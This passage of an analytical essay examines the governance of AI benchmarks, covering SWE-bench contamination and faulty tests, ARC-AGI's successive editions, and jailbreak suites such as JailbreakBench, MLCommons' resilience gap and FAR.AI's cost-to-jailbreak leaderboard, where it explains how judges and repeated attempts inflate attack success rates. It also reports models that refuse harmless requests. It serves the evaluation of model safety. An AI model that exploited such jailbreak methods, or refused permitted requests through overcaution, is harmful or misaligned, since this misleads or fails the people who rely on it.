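This is excellent evidence of exposure, but weaker evidence of how much exposure raised scores. OpenAI published striking examples but didn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. A model may also remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway. One way to measure the effect is to compare scores with those on new tasks of the same kind, or on old tasks that the model can't recall. According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tried the second approach, and its SWE-bench results held up however strictly it filtered out tasks that looked memorised. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, out of the same card because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination.

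Anthropic has an interest in the result, and a filter can only remove the memorized answers it detects. Still, the two companies' findings are compatible. Every model probably saw some of the answers, and newer models are probably also much better programmers. The benchmark can no longer measure how much of a five-point lead comes from memorization and how much from skill.

### Does passing the tests still matter?

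Even a perfectly fair and secret SWE-bench would measure only whether a patch passes the tests. The research organisation METR asked maintainers of software projects like those in the benchmark whether they would accept patches that had passed. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would reject about half, after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, a score of 60% would mean that roughly 30% of the tasks ended in a patch that maintainers would accept.

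The patches came from AI agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer agents may do better. The agents also had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't present the result as a basic limit on what they can do. The finding is a reason to stop treating the score as a measure of usefulness, but it isn't enough to retire the benchmark, because a model that can't pass the tests is unlikely to write acceptable patches.

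### The successor had the same problem

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, which runs a public dashboard of model scores, also switched to it. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that models were approaching the ceiling of older tests. Within eight months, the best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

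In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro less than five months after making it.

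The faults again included tests that were too strict, but also tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The weak tests may help explain how a model could score 80.3% when only about 70% of the tasks were sound. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so they may contain more faults.

The share of tasks with known faults was nearly twice as high in Pro as in Verified, the benchmark it was supposed to replace, where it was 16.4%. The two audits used different methods, so this doesn't prove that Pro was worse. But OpenAI tested Pro for leaks before recommending it and audited its tests only afterwards, even though bad tests were one of its two main arguments against Verified.

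*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for not publishing either audit's verdicts on individual tasks. This omission matters in judging whether the faults were correctable. With a list of the 82 bad tasks, anyone could have re-scored old results on the other 418, much as Epoch AI did after it corrected FrontierMath. The contamination would have remained, but users could have seen how far the faults had distorted the ranking. Without the list, they have to trust OpenAI's findings or repeat the work.

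### Who had the authority?

Nobody could stop others from running SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks are public. OpenAI had paid for the checking and released the set with the original creators, so it was partly a steward, but also a competitor. Latent Space called the retirement an authoritative move that only OpenAI could have made. It also reported that SWE-bench's original creators put the point of saturation at 87–95%, well above scores at the time.

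The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, especially open-source models. The suspicion is fair, but the evidence for it is weak. OpenAI used its own model as an example of contamination, and Latent Space notes that OpenAI endorsed a successor benchmark on which its models trailed Google's.

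OpenAI could retire the benchmark for itself but could only try to persuade others, so each user decided separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, still has a section on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and two other variants. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Epoch AI continues to run it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified*, a database of results from 134 systems, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

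Evidence is more persuasive when others can check it. A joint announcement with the original creators that included the list of faulty tasks would have been more convincing than a decision by one competitor.

### ARC-AGI and planned succession

The ARC Prize Foundation alone manages the ARC-AGI series, and it releases numbered editions instead of waiting for a benchmark to fail before looking for a replacement. The first two editions consist of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into games it has never played and measures how efficiently it learns the rules.

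Each edition has had to be replaced or extended quickly. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the foundation reported that people could solve all of its games while the most advanced models scored under 1%. The gap closed within months:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
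|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best available models | Under 1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |

The July scores come from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and the November ones from ARC Prize and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the two new models. In July the benchmark separated the leaders better than almost any other, since the best score was nearly four times the next. By November, whether the benchmark was finished depended on the setup. Astra's 100% shows that an AI system can solve every game in the test. On the standard setup, scores could still rise and two leading models were nearly nine points apart, so it wasn't saturated. But much of what that setup now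 measures may be how well a model copes with a standard set of tools, since better-suited tools raised Astra's score from 70.3% to 100%.

A steward in this position can keep the standard setup as the official measure for a while, but should already be building the next edition. Eight months is very little time to write new games, test them on people and check them for faults. Meanwhile, developers can report several editions at once, as Anthropic's July system card does with all three.

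The foundation also runs official, verified tests, which gives it a power that SWE-bench's creators lacked. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about how Anthropic's protective policies interfered with independent testing, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified evaluation on Claude Fable 5. Because it can refuse to verify scores, the foundation could also give a retirement some force by setting a date after which it will no longer verify scores on an edition.

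### A procedure for retirement

*BetterBench* left retirement out of its scoring, and the fullest proposal for handling it is *Deprecating Benchmarks*. The paper defines deprecation as no longer using a benchmark on current and future models, and lists seven grounds for it. The benchmark may be saturated or contaminated, or its data may be unbalanced or have a high rate of wrong answers. Its task may have become irrelevant, its assumptions may no longer hold, or the meaning of its labels may have drifted.

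The paper allows for partial deprecation, which means repairing or dropping the bad parts. In one audit of MMLU, 57% of the virology questions examined had errors, compared with 6.49% of questions overall, so a steward might drop virology and keep the rest. If the whole design is out of date, the steward has to retire the benchmark. An example is a test where a model only has to find a single fact in a long document, when real applications need it to find several and reason about them.

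The procedure has three stages:

1. **Assessment.** The steward regularly reviews scores, published criticism and users' complaints, and decides which parts of the benchmark remain valid.
2. **Reporting.** A public report gives the reasons and evidence, the version affected, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on how to read old results.
3. **Notification.** The steward posts a notice wherever the benchmark originally appeared, marks it in catalogues, and contacts users who depend on it for important decisions.

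If the developers have disappeared or refuse to act, a government agency or industry body could deprecate the benchmark for them. The agency or body would have to offer an appeal, with a contact person, a deadline and the option of a partial repair. The paper suggests that the European Union's AI Office could keep a list of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.

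Most of this proposal is sensible, and following it would have improved OpenAI's retirement of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave reasons and an alternative, but it didn't list the affected tasks or provide a way to appeal. The proposal is weaker on how to decide whether to retire a benchmark. It deliberately sets no thresholds, so two honest stewards could look at the same 16% of faulty tasks and reach opposite conclusions.

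*Deprecating Benchmarks* requires a deprecation report to suggest an alternative, which is risky. Its mock report retires the original SWE-bench as of November 2025 and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. OpenAI abandoned Verified three months after that date, and then abandoned the successor it had chosen. A report should name an alternative only if someone has audited it for the fault that ended the old benchmark, and otherwise state that there isn't one yet.

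### What old benchmarks are still good for

The main objection to retirement is that old tests remain useful. Developers can run them as regression checks, to make sure a new model hasn't lost an ability its predecessor had. Historians of the field need long series of scores on the same test. The proposal permits archiving and research on benchmarks, but its definition of deprecation rules out testing new models, which would end both uses.

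A saturated benchmark can no longer rank the best models, but it is still useful for checking whether a new model has regressed. If a developer's models have scored 98% on Math-500 for a year and the latest scores 90%, something has gone wrong, because chance moves a score at that level by only about 0.6 points. A contaminated benchmark is less reliable for this, because a model that has lost some of its skill may still reproduce memorized answers.

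The case for keeping a benchmark to preserve a long time series is weaker than it sounds. Scores on a saturated test flatten at the ceiling, which careless readers may mistake for a halt in progress, and contamination makes scores rise too steeply. Test conditions also rarely stay fixed for long. In February 2026 Epoch AI gave models better tools and more tokens on SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly. The change broke the series. Epoch re-ran key models, and its default graph now leaves out all earlier results. OpenAI retired the benchmark the same month for an unrelated reason.

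The best arrangement is close to Epoch AI's, which keeps the test available, runs it when useful, and puts the warning next to the score. A retirement notice should forbid a specific claim, such as that a higher score on SWE-bench Verified shows that one leading model programs better than another. *Deprecating Benchmarks* goes further and suggests that regulators could keep models off the market for having been tested on deprecated benchmarks. That would punish developers for running an extra check. Regulators need only refuse to accept the old score as evidence of what a model can do now.

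## Jailbreak suites and what they can safely publish

A retired image benchmark can usually stay online without harm, but a retired jailbreak suite left online could give attackers a collection of tested attacks. Its steward has to consider misuse at every step, and two technical problems make this harder.

Developers block old jailbreak attacks and people invent new ones, so a suite with fixed items soon measures resistance to outdated attacks. Responses to harmful requests are also harder to score than image labels. A photograph of an oak leaf has one right label, but a model can respond to a request for a scam email in countless ways, and a judge has to decide which responses are harmful. A large test produces thousands of responses, so the judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes affect the score.

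That score is usually an attack success rate, the share of requests, or of responses, that the judge counts as successful jailbreaks. If a model answers each of 100 requests ten times and gives exactly one harmful answer to each of 50 requests, the rate is 50% by request but 5% by response.

### How JailbreakBench works

Early jailbreak researchers calculated success in incompatible ways, and many kept their prompts secret, so nobody else could check their results. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried to solve both problems with an open benchmark, *JailbreakBench*. They modelled it on RobustBench, a 2021 leaderboard that measures how well image classifiers cope with pictures altered to fool them. Five of JailbreakBench's twelve founders had also built RobustBench, and they reused its website code. They couldn't reuse its scoring, which checks whether a classifier's answer matches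 the label, because researchers had no agreed definition of a successful jailbreak.

The test has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, such as fraud and malware. Its creators wrote 55 of them and took the rest from earlier collections. Each harmful request is paired with a benign one on the same topic. For example, a request for a plan for a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have misused donations.

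The benign requests help identify models that resist attacks by refusing everything. Without any added defence, the open model Vicuna refused 9% of the benign requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60%. Llama-2 also resisted three of the four attacks in the first round almost completely, but that looks less impressive given how many harmless requests it refused. The organisers flag any model or defence that refuses more than 90% of the benign requests, a lenient limit that Llama-2 stays well below.

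Anyone can submit an attack:

1. The entrant finds one prompt for each harmful request that works on Vicuna, and another that works on Llama-2, leaving blanks where the attack fails.
2. The entrant runs the benchmark's software, which sends the prompts to the models and has the judge score the responses.
3. The entrant uploads the results, including the prompts, the attack's settings and the kind of access to the model that it needs.
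4. The organisers may check the responses by hand, and can flag an entry if the judge has wrongly counted many harmless responses as jailbreaks.

Entrants may not use the benchmark's judge while building an attack or a defence. An automated attack can try thousands of prompts, and if the official judge scored each one, the attack could overfit by finding prompts whose responses the judge wrongly marks as harmful.

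The ban on using the benchmark's judge to guide attacks is hard to enforce, because the judge is public and entrants work on their own computers. The sample submission in the project's instructions lists "jailbreakbench" as the judge that guided the attack. That example may predate the ban, but a newcomer could reasonably copy it. The manual checks are a better safeguard, though the organisers only reserve the right to make them.

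The organisers also compete on their own leaderboard. Members of the founding team invented two of the first four attacks, including the one that did best on average. The open archive makes this conflict of interest tolerable, since anyone who doubts a score can download the prompts and rerun them.

### Choosing the judge

Chao and colleagues chose a judge by comparing six candidates on 300 examples. Two hundred were jailbreak attempts with the models' responses. Three experts labelled these, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the majority view became the official label. The other 100 were harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones.

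| Judge | Agreement with the official answers | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

String matching looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a jailbreak. The percentages in the table imply that 110 of the 300 responses were harmful and 190 were not. A judge that labeled every response harmless would have been right 63% of the time, more often than string matching was.

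As a judge, Llama-3-70B was more accurate than GPT-4 by one example out of 300. The organisers chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public, so anyone can keep running exactly the same judge, whereas OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-4. This is a good reason to choose between two judges that are about equally accurate. But the 200 jailbreak attempts among the examples came from just three attacks, and the judge may be less accurate on responses to newer ones.

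### Is JailbreakBench community-maintained?

Chao and colleagues expected the benchmark to be "to a large extent community-driven". Ecosyste.ms' *jailbreakbench*, an outside record of the main code repository, lists eleven pull requests up to about September 2025. Seven came from an account that appears to belong to Edoardo Debenedetti, one of the founders, and four other people made one each. The record doesn't show whether the organisers accepted those four. Nine people had opened issues, which users file to report problems and submit attacks.

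The main repository last changed on 4 April 2025, according to data Ecosyste.ms collected that August. The attack prompts are in a separate archive, which changed on 6 November 2024. Ecosyste.ms collected its data on the archive that same day, so the archive may have changed since.

JailbreakBench is better described as open to contributions than as community-maintained. It has a written procedure for adding attacks, defences and models, but there is no sign that outsiders have changed the 100 requests or the judge, or that the founders have given up control. An outsider's attack does join the public archive, where other people can use it to test defences, so it contributes more than a model submitted for scoring.

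A lack of updates to the repository is also a bigger problem for this benchmark than it would be for a photograph benchmark. Its four standard target models date from 2023 and early 2024. Unless somebody adds newer models and attacks, its leaderboard is mainly a historical record.

### The MLCommons benchmark, versions 0.5 to 1.0

MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, built its jailbreak benchmark on AILuminate, its general safety test for chatbots. AILuminate sends plain harmful requests to a system and counts the unsafe responses. The jailbreak benchmark sends each request twice, once plainly and once rewritten as an attack, and compares the results. Its main measure is the resilience gap:

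resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

A gap of zero means the attacks made no difference. A system with a small gap can still be unsafe if it already complies with many plain requests.

Version 0.5 came out on 15 October 2025. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 open-weight text systems on 1,200 requests in twelve hazard categories. The share of safe responses fell from 79.89% without attacks to 60.07% with them. MLCommons also graded each system on its unsafe responses with and without attacks, and 35 of the 39 had a worse grade under attack.

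The grades compare each system with a reference system. "Good" means that a system's rate of unsafe responses to plain requests is between half and one and a half times the reference system's. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the public results page, puts those limits at 7.7% and 23.1%, so the reference rate must have been about 15.4%. A system could give unsafe responses to more than a fifth of plain requests and still earn a "Good". The page identifies the systems only by number, so a buyer couldn't use the grades to choose one.

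Version 0.7, from February 2026, classifies attacks into eight categories and 17 narrower types, with rules that give each attack exactly one place. It contains no scores. MLCommons stated clearly that it was not a benchmark release, but someone who sees only the version numbers 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 would expect three sets of results.

**Version 1.0** followed in October 2026, although MLCommons had planned it for the first quarter of the year. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, name the eight open-weight systems they tested, and explain how they chose the requests:

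1. They ran the roughly 12,000 requests in AILuminate's public practice set on 12 systems.
2. They kept requests that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of the systems.
3. In each of 11 hazard categories, they ranked these by how many systems had responded safely, and took the top 75.
4. Two people picked 24 clear, short requests from each 75, which made 264 in all.

This selection favours requests that most but not all systems refuse, which leaves plenty of room for attacks to increase harmful responses. It suits measuring how much an attack changes a system's behaviour, but the scores can't be used to estimate how systems behave on harmful requests in general.

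The judge first checks whether the response is a refusal. If it isn't, the judge scores it from 0 to 2 on both whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so a response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it counts as unsafe.

MLCommons ran twelve attacks but left one out of the results because the judge couldn't score it properly. With the other eleven, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The largest increases were in categories where systems had been safest. For violent crimes, the unsafe share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. With 24 requests to each of eight systems, 1.56% is three responses out of 192.

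### Why the two gaps can't be compared

The gap fell from 19.8 points to 7.57 in a year, but Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models became much more resistant. Between the two versions, MLCommons changed the systems, the requests, the attacks and the judge, and kept little more than the formula.

The choice of systems alone has a large effect on the average gap. The three smaller systems in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the figure for version 0.5. Since the overall average was 7.57, the five larger systems must have averaged slightly below zero. MLCommons had selected ten systems, but two dropped out when the company hosting them changed its service. The target of five systems per size group suggests that both were small. If so, and if their gaps had been similar to those of the other small systems, the overall average would have been about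 ten points.

The division by size is also fragile. The limit for a small system is 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B counts as large. Moving it to the small group would reduce that group's average gap from about 21 points to less than 16.

Three of the larger systems, including Gemma, gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or produced harmful responses that the judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which. Some developers may train models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Neither benchmark currently tests for this, since JailbreakBench's benign requests are in plain language.

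### How judge errors change the results

Maple and colleagues measured their judge against people's labels for 859 responses. It passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe, and flagged 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe. To see what such errors do to a score, let *p* be the true share of unsafe responses, *m* the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses, and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Then:

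reported share = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If a system never gave an unsafe response, *p* would be zero and the reported share would equal *f*, or 37.9%. The benchmark reported only 18.65% under attack, so the judge must have flagged a far smaller share of safe responses there than in the check. This is probably because the benchmark produced more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The 859 responses came from only 15 requests. Nine people labelled 40 of the responses in a trial, and each remaining response had one labeller.

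Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the published scores. The resilience gap would still be informative if the judge had the same error rates with and without attacks. The false alarms would then cancel out, and the reported gap would be the true gap multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*), making it too small.

However, responses to attacks are harder to judge than ordinary ones, which could push the error the other way. Suppose, as an invented example, that 7% of responses are unsafe in both conditions and the judge misses 16.4% of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of the safe responses to plain requests but 13% of the safe responses to attacks, the reported unsafe share rises from 10.5% to 17.9%, a gap of 7.4 points, even though the systems' behaviour did not change. The real gap is probably not all error, but the published figures don't rule that out.

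Any steward who picks a judge has to decide which errors to accept. For version 0.5, Goel and colleagues compared five candidates. One missed 11.4% of the unsafe responses but flagged 75.9% of the safe ones, while another missed 84.8% of the unsafe responses and flagged 1.3% of the safe ones. They preferred false alarms to missed harm and chose a judge that missed 17.1% of the unsafe responses and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones, but wrote that this accuracy would not be acceptable in a version 1.0. A year later, the judge in version 1.0 missed about the same share of unsafe responses and flagged a larger share of safe ones. The two checks used different responses, so the new judge may not be worse, but there is no evidence that it reached the standard MLCommons had set.

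MLCommons defends its grades by arguing that the same judge grades every system, so its errors affect them all equally. This is partly true, but a judge may make more mistakes on long or oddly formatted responses, which some systems produce more often than others.

### When a different judge reverses the ranking

An October 2026 experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the judge. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the results in three ways: by string matching, with a classifier trained on people's preferences, and with the language model Qwen3 following detailed instructions. The success rate is the share of requests for which an attack succeeded. If an attack produced several responses to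 a request, one successful response was enough. The table gives averages for three of the attacks and for each model.

| | String matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Attack B | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Attack C | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Vicuna, all eight attacks | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, all eight attacks | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
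| Llama 2, all eight attacks | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

Attack A ranked first of the eight attacks when scored by string matching and last when scored by Qwen3. The team read 50 of the final responses to it, and 31 only restated the request. These 31 contained no refusal but gave an attacker nothing useful.

Neither the classifier nor Qwen3 was consistently stricter. The classifier gave attack A a much higher score than Qwen3 did, but counted no successes for attack B. Nobody has checked Qwen3's accuracy on these responses, so its scores can't serve as a gold standard. Attack C came first when Qwen3 was the judge, and the same version of Qwen3 had helped write that attack's prompts. JailbreakBench's ban is meant to prevent this kind of overlap. MLCommons has a similar rule but accidentally broke it by testing a model that had helped generate one of the attacks. It disclosed the overlap and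 calculated that the effect was too small to change the model's grade.

In Nguyen and colleagues' results, the judges reversed the order of some attacks, but all three ranked the models in the same order, with Vicuna the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least. A buyer comparing these models would have reached the same decision with any of the judges, but a researcher looking for the most dangerous attack would have reached an answer that depended on the judge. Three models are too few to show that model rankings are usually this stable, especially since these three differ widely.

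### How many tries does an attacker get?

An attack success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 90 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. A paper that allows 90 tries would therefore report a 60% success rate, while a paper that allows one try would report 1% for the same attack. Real tries are seldom independent, because a model that firmly refuses a request once will often refuse it again.

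Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect by sending Llama 2 the 50 harmful requests without any attack. With one response to each request, none of the three judges found a success. With 100 responses to each, at an ordinary setting for randomness, the success rate was 100% by string matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One researcher who read the responses informally judged it to be 42%. Llama 2 therefore probably gave harmful responses to many requests that it had refused at first.

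Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so a judge that is good enough for single responses may be useless for choosing the worst of a hundred. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, an attack that gets 90 tries per request and never works would still appear to succeed on about 60% of requests. At JailbreakBench's false-alarm rate of 11.6%, the same attack would need only 25 tries to appear to succeed on 95%.

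The number of tries can also help reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, one attack beat another by 64% to 32% when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and its rival only one. When both could generate up to five, the first attack lost by 16% to 66%. The first attack also searched for prompts differently in the two comparisons, so the number of tries explains only part of the reversal.

A steward can respond by measuring effort instead of a rate. The research organisation FAR.AI does this in a leaderboard launched in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cyber attacks, and estimates what it would cost an attacker to find one. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude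 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures are easier to interpret than a success rate, but they apply only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools.

### The case for publishing and the case for withholding

JailbreakBench and MLCommons have made nearly opposite decisions about disclosure:

| Material | JailbreakBench | MLCommons version 1.0 |
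|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Published | Taken from a public set |
| Attack prompts | Published | Withheld |
| Names of the attacks | Published | Withheld, apart from their broad categories |
| Judge | Model and instructions published | Scoring rules and error rates published, models and instructions withheld |
| Results | Each attack on each model | Each system overall; hazards and attack categories only as averages across systems |

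Chao and colleagues' argument for publishing rests on four premises:

1. Other researchers need the exact prompts to check a result or compare defences fairly.
2. The code for most attacks is already public, so attackers can produce such prompts themselves.
3. Most of the information that the requests ask for is available through search engines.
4. Developers can train models on the published prompts to make them safer.

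Maple and colleagues' argument for withholding also has four:

1. Developers can train on published prompts and improve their scores without making their models safer in general.
2. Developers can also tune a model's responses to suit a published judge.
3. Tested prompts save attackers effort and skill, and nobody can recall them after publication.
4. Authorised reviewers can check the evidence privately, so withholding it doesn't prevent scrutiny.

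Publishing the exact prompts helps others check a result. Anyone can rerun JailbreakBench's prompts on open-weight models, and Chao and colleagues found that using a hosting service instead of a local computer changed success rates by at most three points. Published prompts are less useful for checking results on commercial models, because the models change. One attack succeeded on 47% of the requests with GPT-3.5, but after the team released the prompts, its success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, so anyone who reran the test then could not have confirmed the original figure.

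**Training on the test.** Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against that attack. They would count this as a benefit of publishing, while Maple and colleagues would count it as damage to the test. Who is right depends on whether the patch stopped the whole type of attack or only the published prompts, and only unpublished prompts of the same type could settle that. A steward therefore needs both published and unpublished prompts, even though there is little evidence that hiding data delays saturation.

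AILuminate has a public practice set and a private official set. But version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark took its requests from the public set, so developers may already have trained their models to refuse those requests when they are made without a jailbreak. This would lower the share of unsafe responses without attacks and make the resilience gap look larger. MLCommons plans to use the private set in future.

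The prompts can leak in other ways too. MLCommons invites outsiders to propose attacks, so some of them may know part of the test. For version 0.5, it privately described the attacks to the owners of the systems it had tested. This follows the practice in computer security of reporting a flaw to the manufacturer and typically waiting 30 to 90 days before publishing it. The practice works well when the manufacturer can fix the flaw permanently, but in a benchmark it reveals the prompts to the companies being tested. Under its version 1.0 policy, MLCommons tells developers what kind of failure it found but doesn't share the prompts.

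Keeping prompts secret also limits which models MLCommons can test. Companies see every prompt sent to the models they run, which is partly why MLCommons tested only open-weight models. Its results leave out the commercial models that most people use.

The claim that attackers can already make their own jailbreak prompts is a strong defense of publishing old attacks on weakly defended models. FAR.AI reports that some of the building blocks of its successful attacks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. The claim fails for a new attack on a well-defended model. If finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would cost more than $14,000, publishing one would save every attacker that expense. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks.

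In 2024, the claim about search engines was reasonable for most of JailbreakBench's requests, such as those for scam emails. It is much weaker for weapons capable of mass harm, where a lack of specialist knowledge may be what stops an attacker. Open-weight models increase the risk, because their developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. A single rule for all prompts therefore makes little sense. A steward could safely publish most plain requests, along with attacks that no longer work on current models, and withhold working attacks in the most dangerous fields.

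Results can also be hazardous, because they show an attacker which model to try. MLCommons doesn't publish any system's score for a particular hazard, and for weapons of mass harm it expects never to publish more than averages across all systems. Child-safety experts advised that each system's score for child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons hopes to publish those scores once it can attach a proper margin of error.

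FAR.AI instead named the model, announcing that an attacker could break Grok 4.5's safeguards against cyber misuse for $24. On balance, this seems right for a commercial model. A determined attacker will try several models anyway and soon find the weakest, but customers and regulators probably wouldn't learn about the weakness without the announcement. The developer can also still fix the problem. The case for naming an open-weight model is weaker, since a fix won't reach the copies already in use.

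**Controlled access.** The argument for withholding depends on whether private review can substitute for publication. MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses, human labels and scores, and offers them to authorised auditors and researchers. So far, it reports one such review, in which a member organisation examined the attack code. This review was not independent, because members of the consortium develop and sell AI systems. Checking the attack code also can't show whether the judge scored the responses correctly.

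A useful audit would not need to reveal a single prompt. An outside auditor could draw 400 responses at random from each condition, have experts label them without knowing the judge's verdicts, and publish the resulting gap. If the true unsafe shares are close to the reported 11.08% and 18.65%, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.1108 × 0.8892/400 + 0.1865 × 0.8135/400) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

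An audit of 800 labelled responses would be precise enough to show whether the 7.57-point gap is mostly real or mostly judge error. That is fewer than the 859 MLCommons has already paid for. The auditor would have to be free to publish the result even if MLCommons or the developers disliked it.

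## Which governance rules other technical fields can adopt

Structural biologists, chemists, electrical engineers and sociologists also have to compare rival methods, and some of them now use rules like those of machine learning benchmarks. The case for borrowing a rule has five steps:

1. The rule made scores more trustworthy in machine learning.
2. It did so through a mechanism that researchers understand.
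3. The mechanism works only under certain conditions.
4. The other field meets those conditions.
5. The rule should therefore make scores more trustworthy there too.

A limit on submissions reduces overfitting only while the test answers stay hidden, so a field that publishes its answers gains nothing from adopting this rule.

Five conditions decide most cases:

- **An agreed target.** Rival groups accept the same definition of a good result.
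- **Cheap, repeatable scoring.** Anyone who scores the same entry twice gets the same number, at a cost the field can afford.
- **Answers that can stay hidden or arrive later.** Nobody can build a method around an answer that nobody has seen.
- **Several rival groups.** There is something to compare, and somebody has a motive to check the winner.
- **Paid upkeep.** Somebody has the time to correct errors and run the scoring.

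Few rules need all five. Version numbers, for example, are useful even to a single group that tests its own methods every year.

A field that copies one of these rules can reasonably expect more trustworthy scores, since the ImageNet contest gave a fair comparison. It can only hope for faster research, because how much the contest sped up deep learning is unknown.

### CASP and its unpublished answers

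A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory is slow. Every two years since 1994, CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested methods of calculating the shape from the amino acid sequence. CASP has the three elements of the common task framework, with the public archive of known structures as training data. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) names blind testing and independent assessors as the core of CASP.

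CASP (2026) sets out the timetable for the latest round, CASP17:

1. From spring until 10 July, laboratories that were about to finish measuring a structure offered it as a target. They promised to keep it out of papers, preprints, talks and public databases until the predictions were in.
2. From late April to the end of July, the organisers released the sequences. According to CASP's *Target Submission Form*, entrants had two to four weeks for each target.
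3. The laboratories handed over the measured structures by 1 September.
4. Independent assessors compared the predictions with the measurements. An assessor may not compete in the area that he or she judges.
5. The organisers published the predictions and scores just before a conference in Rome at the end of November. Entrants who had not described their methods in an abstract could not give a talk.

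This is a stronger safeguard than a private test set. A company can train on every public protein structure and every page of the web without seeing the answer, because the answer isn't public yet. Each target is also used only once, so teams can't gradually adapt to it as they can to a fixed test set. The safeguard still depends on the laboratories keeping their promise, and it is weaker when a target closely resembles a protein whose structure is already known, so the organisers ask for targets without such relatives.

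### How CASP judged AlphaFold

One of CASP's main measures for single proteins is GDT_TS. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts how many amino acids end up close to their true positions. If *P*ₓ is the percentage within *x* ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then:

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

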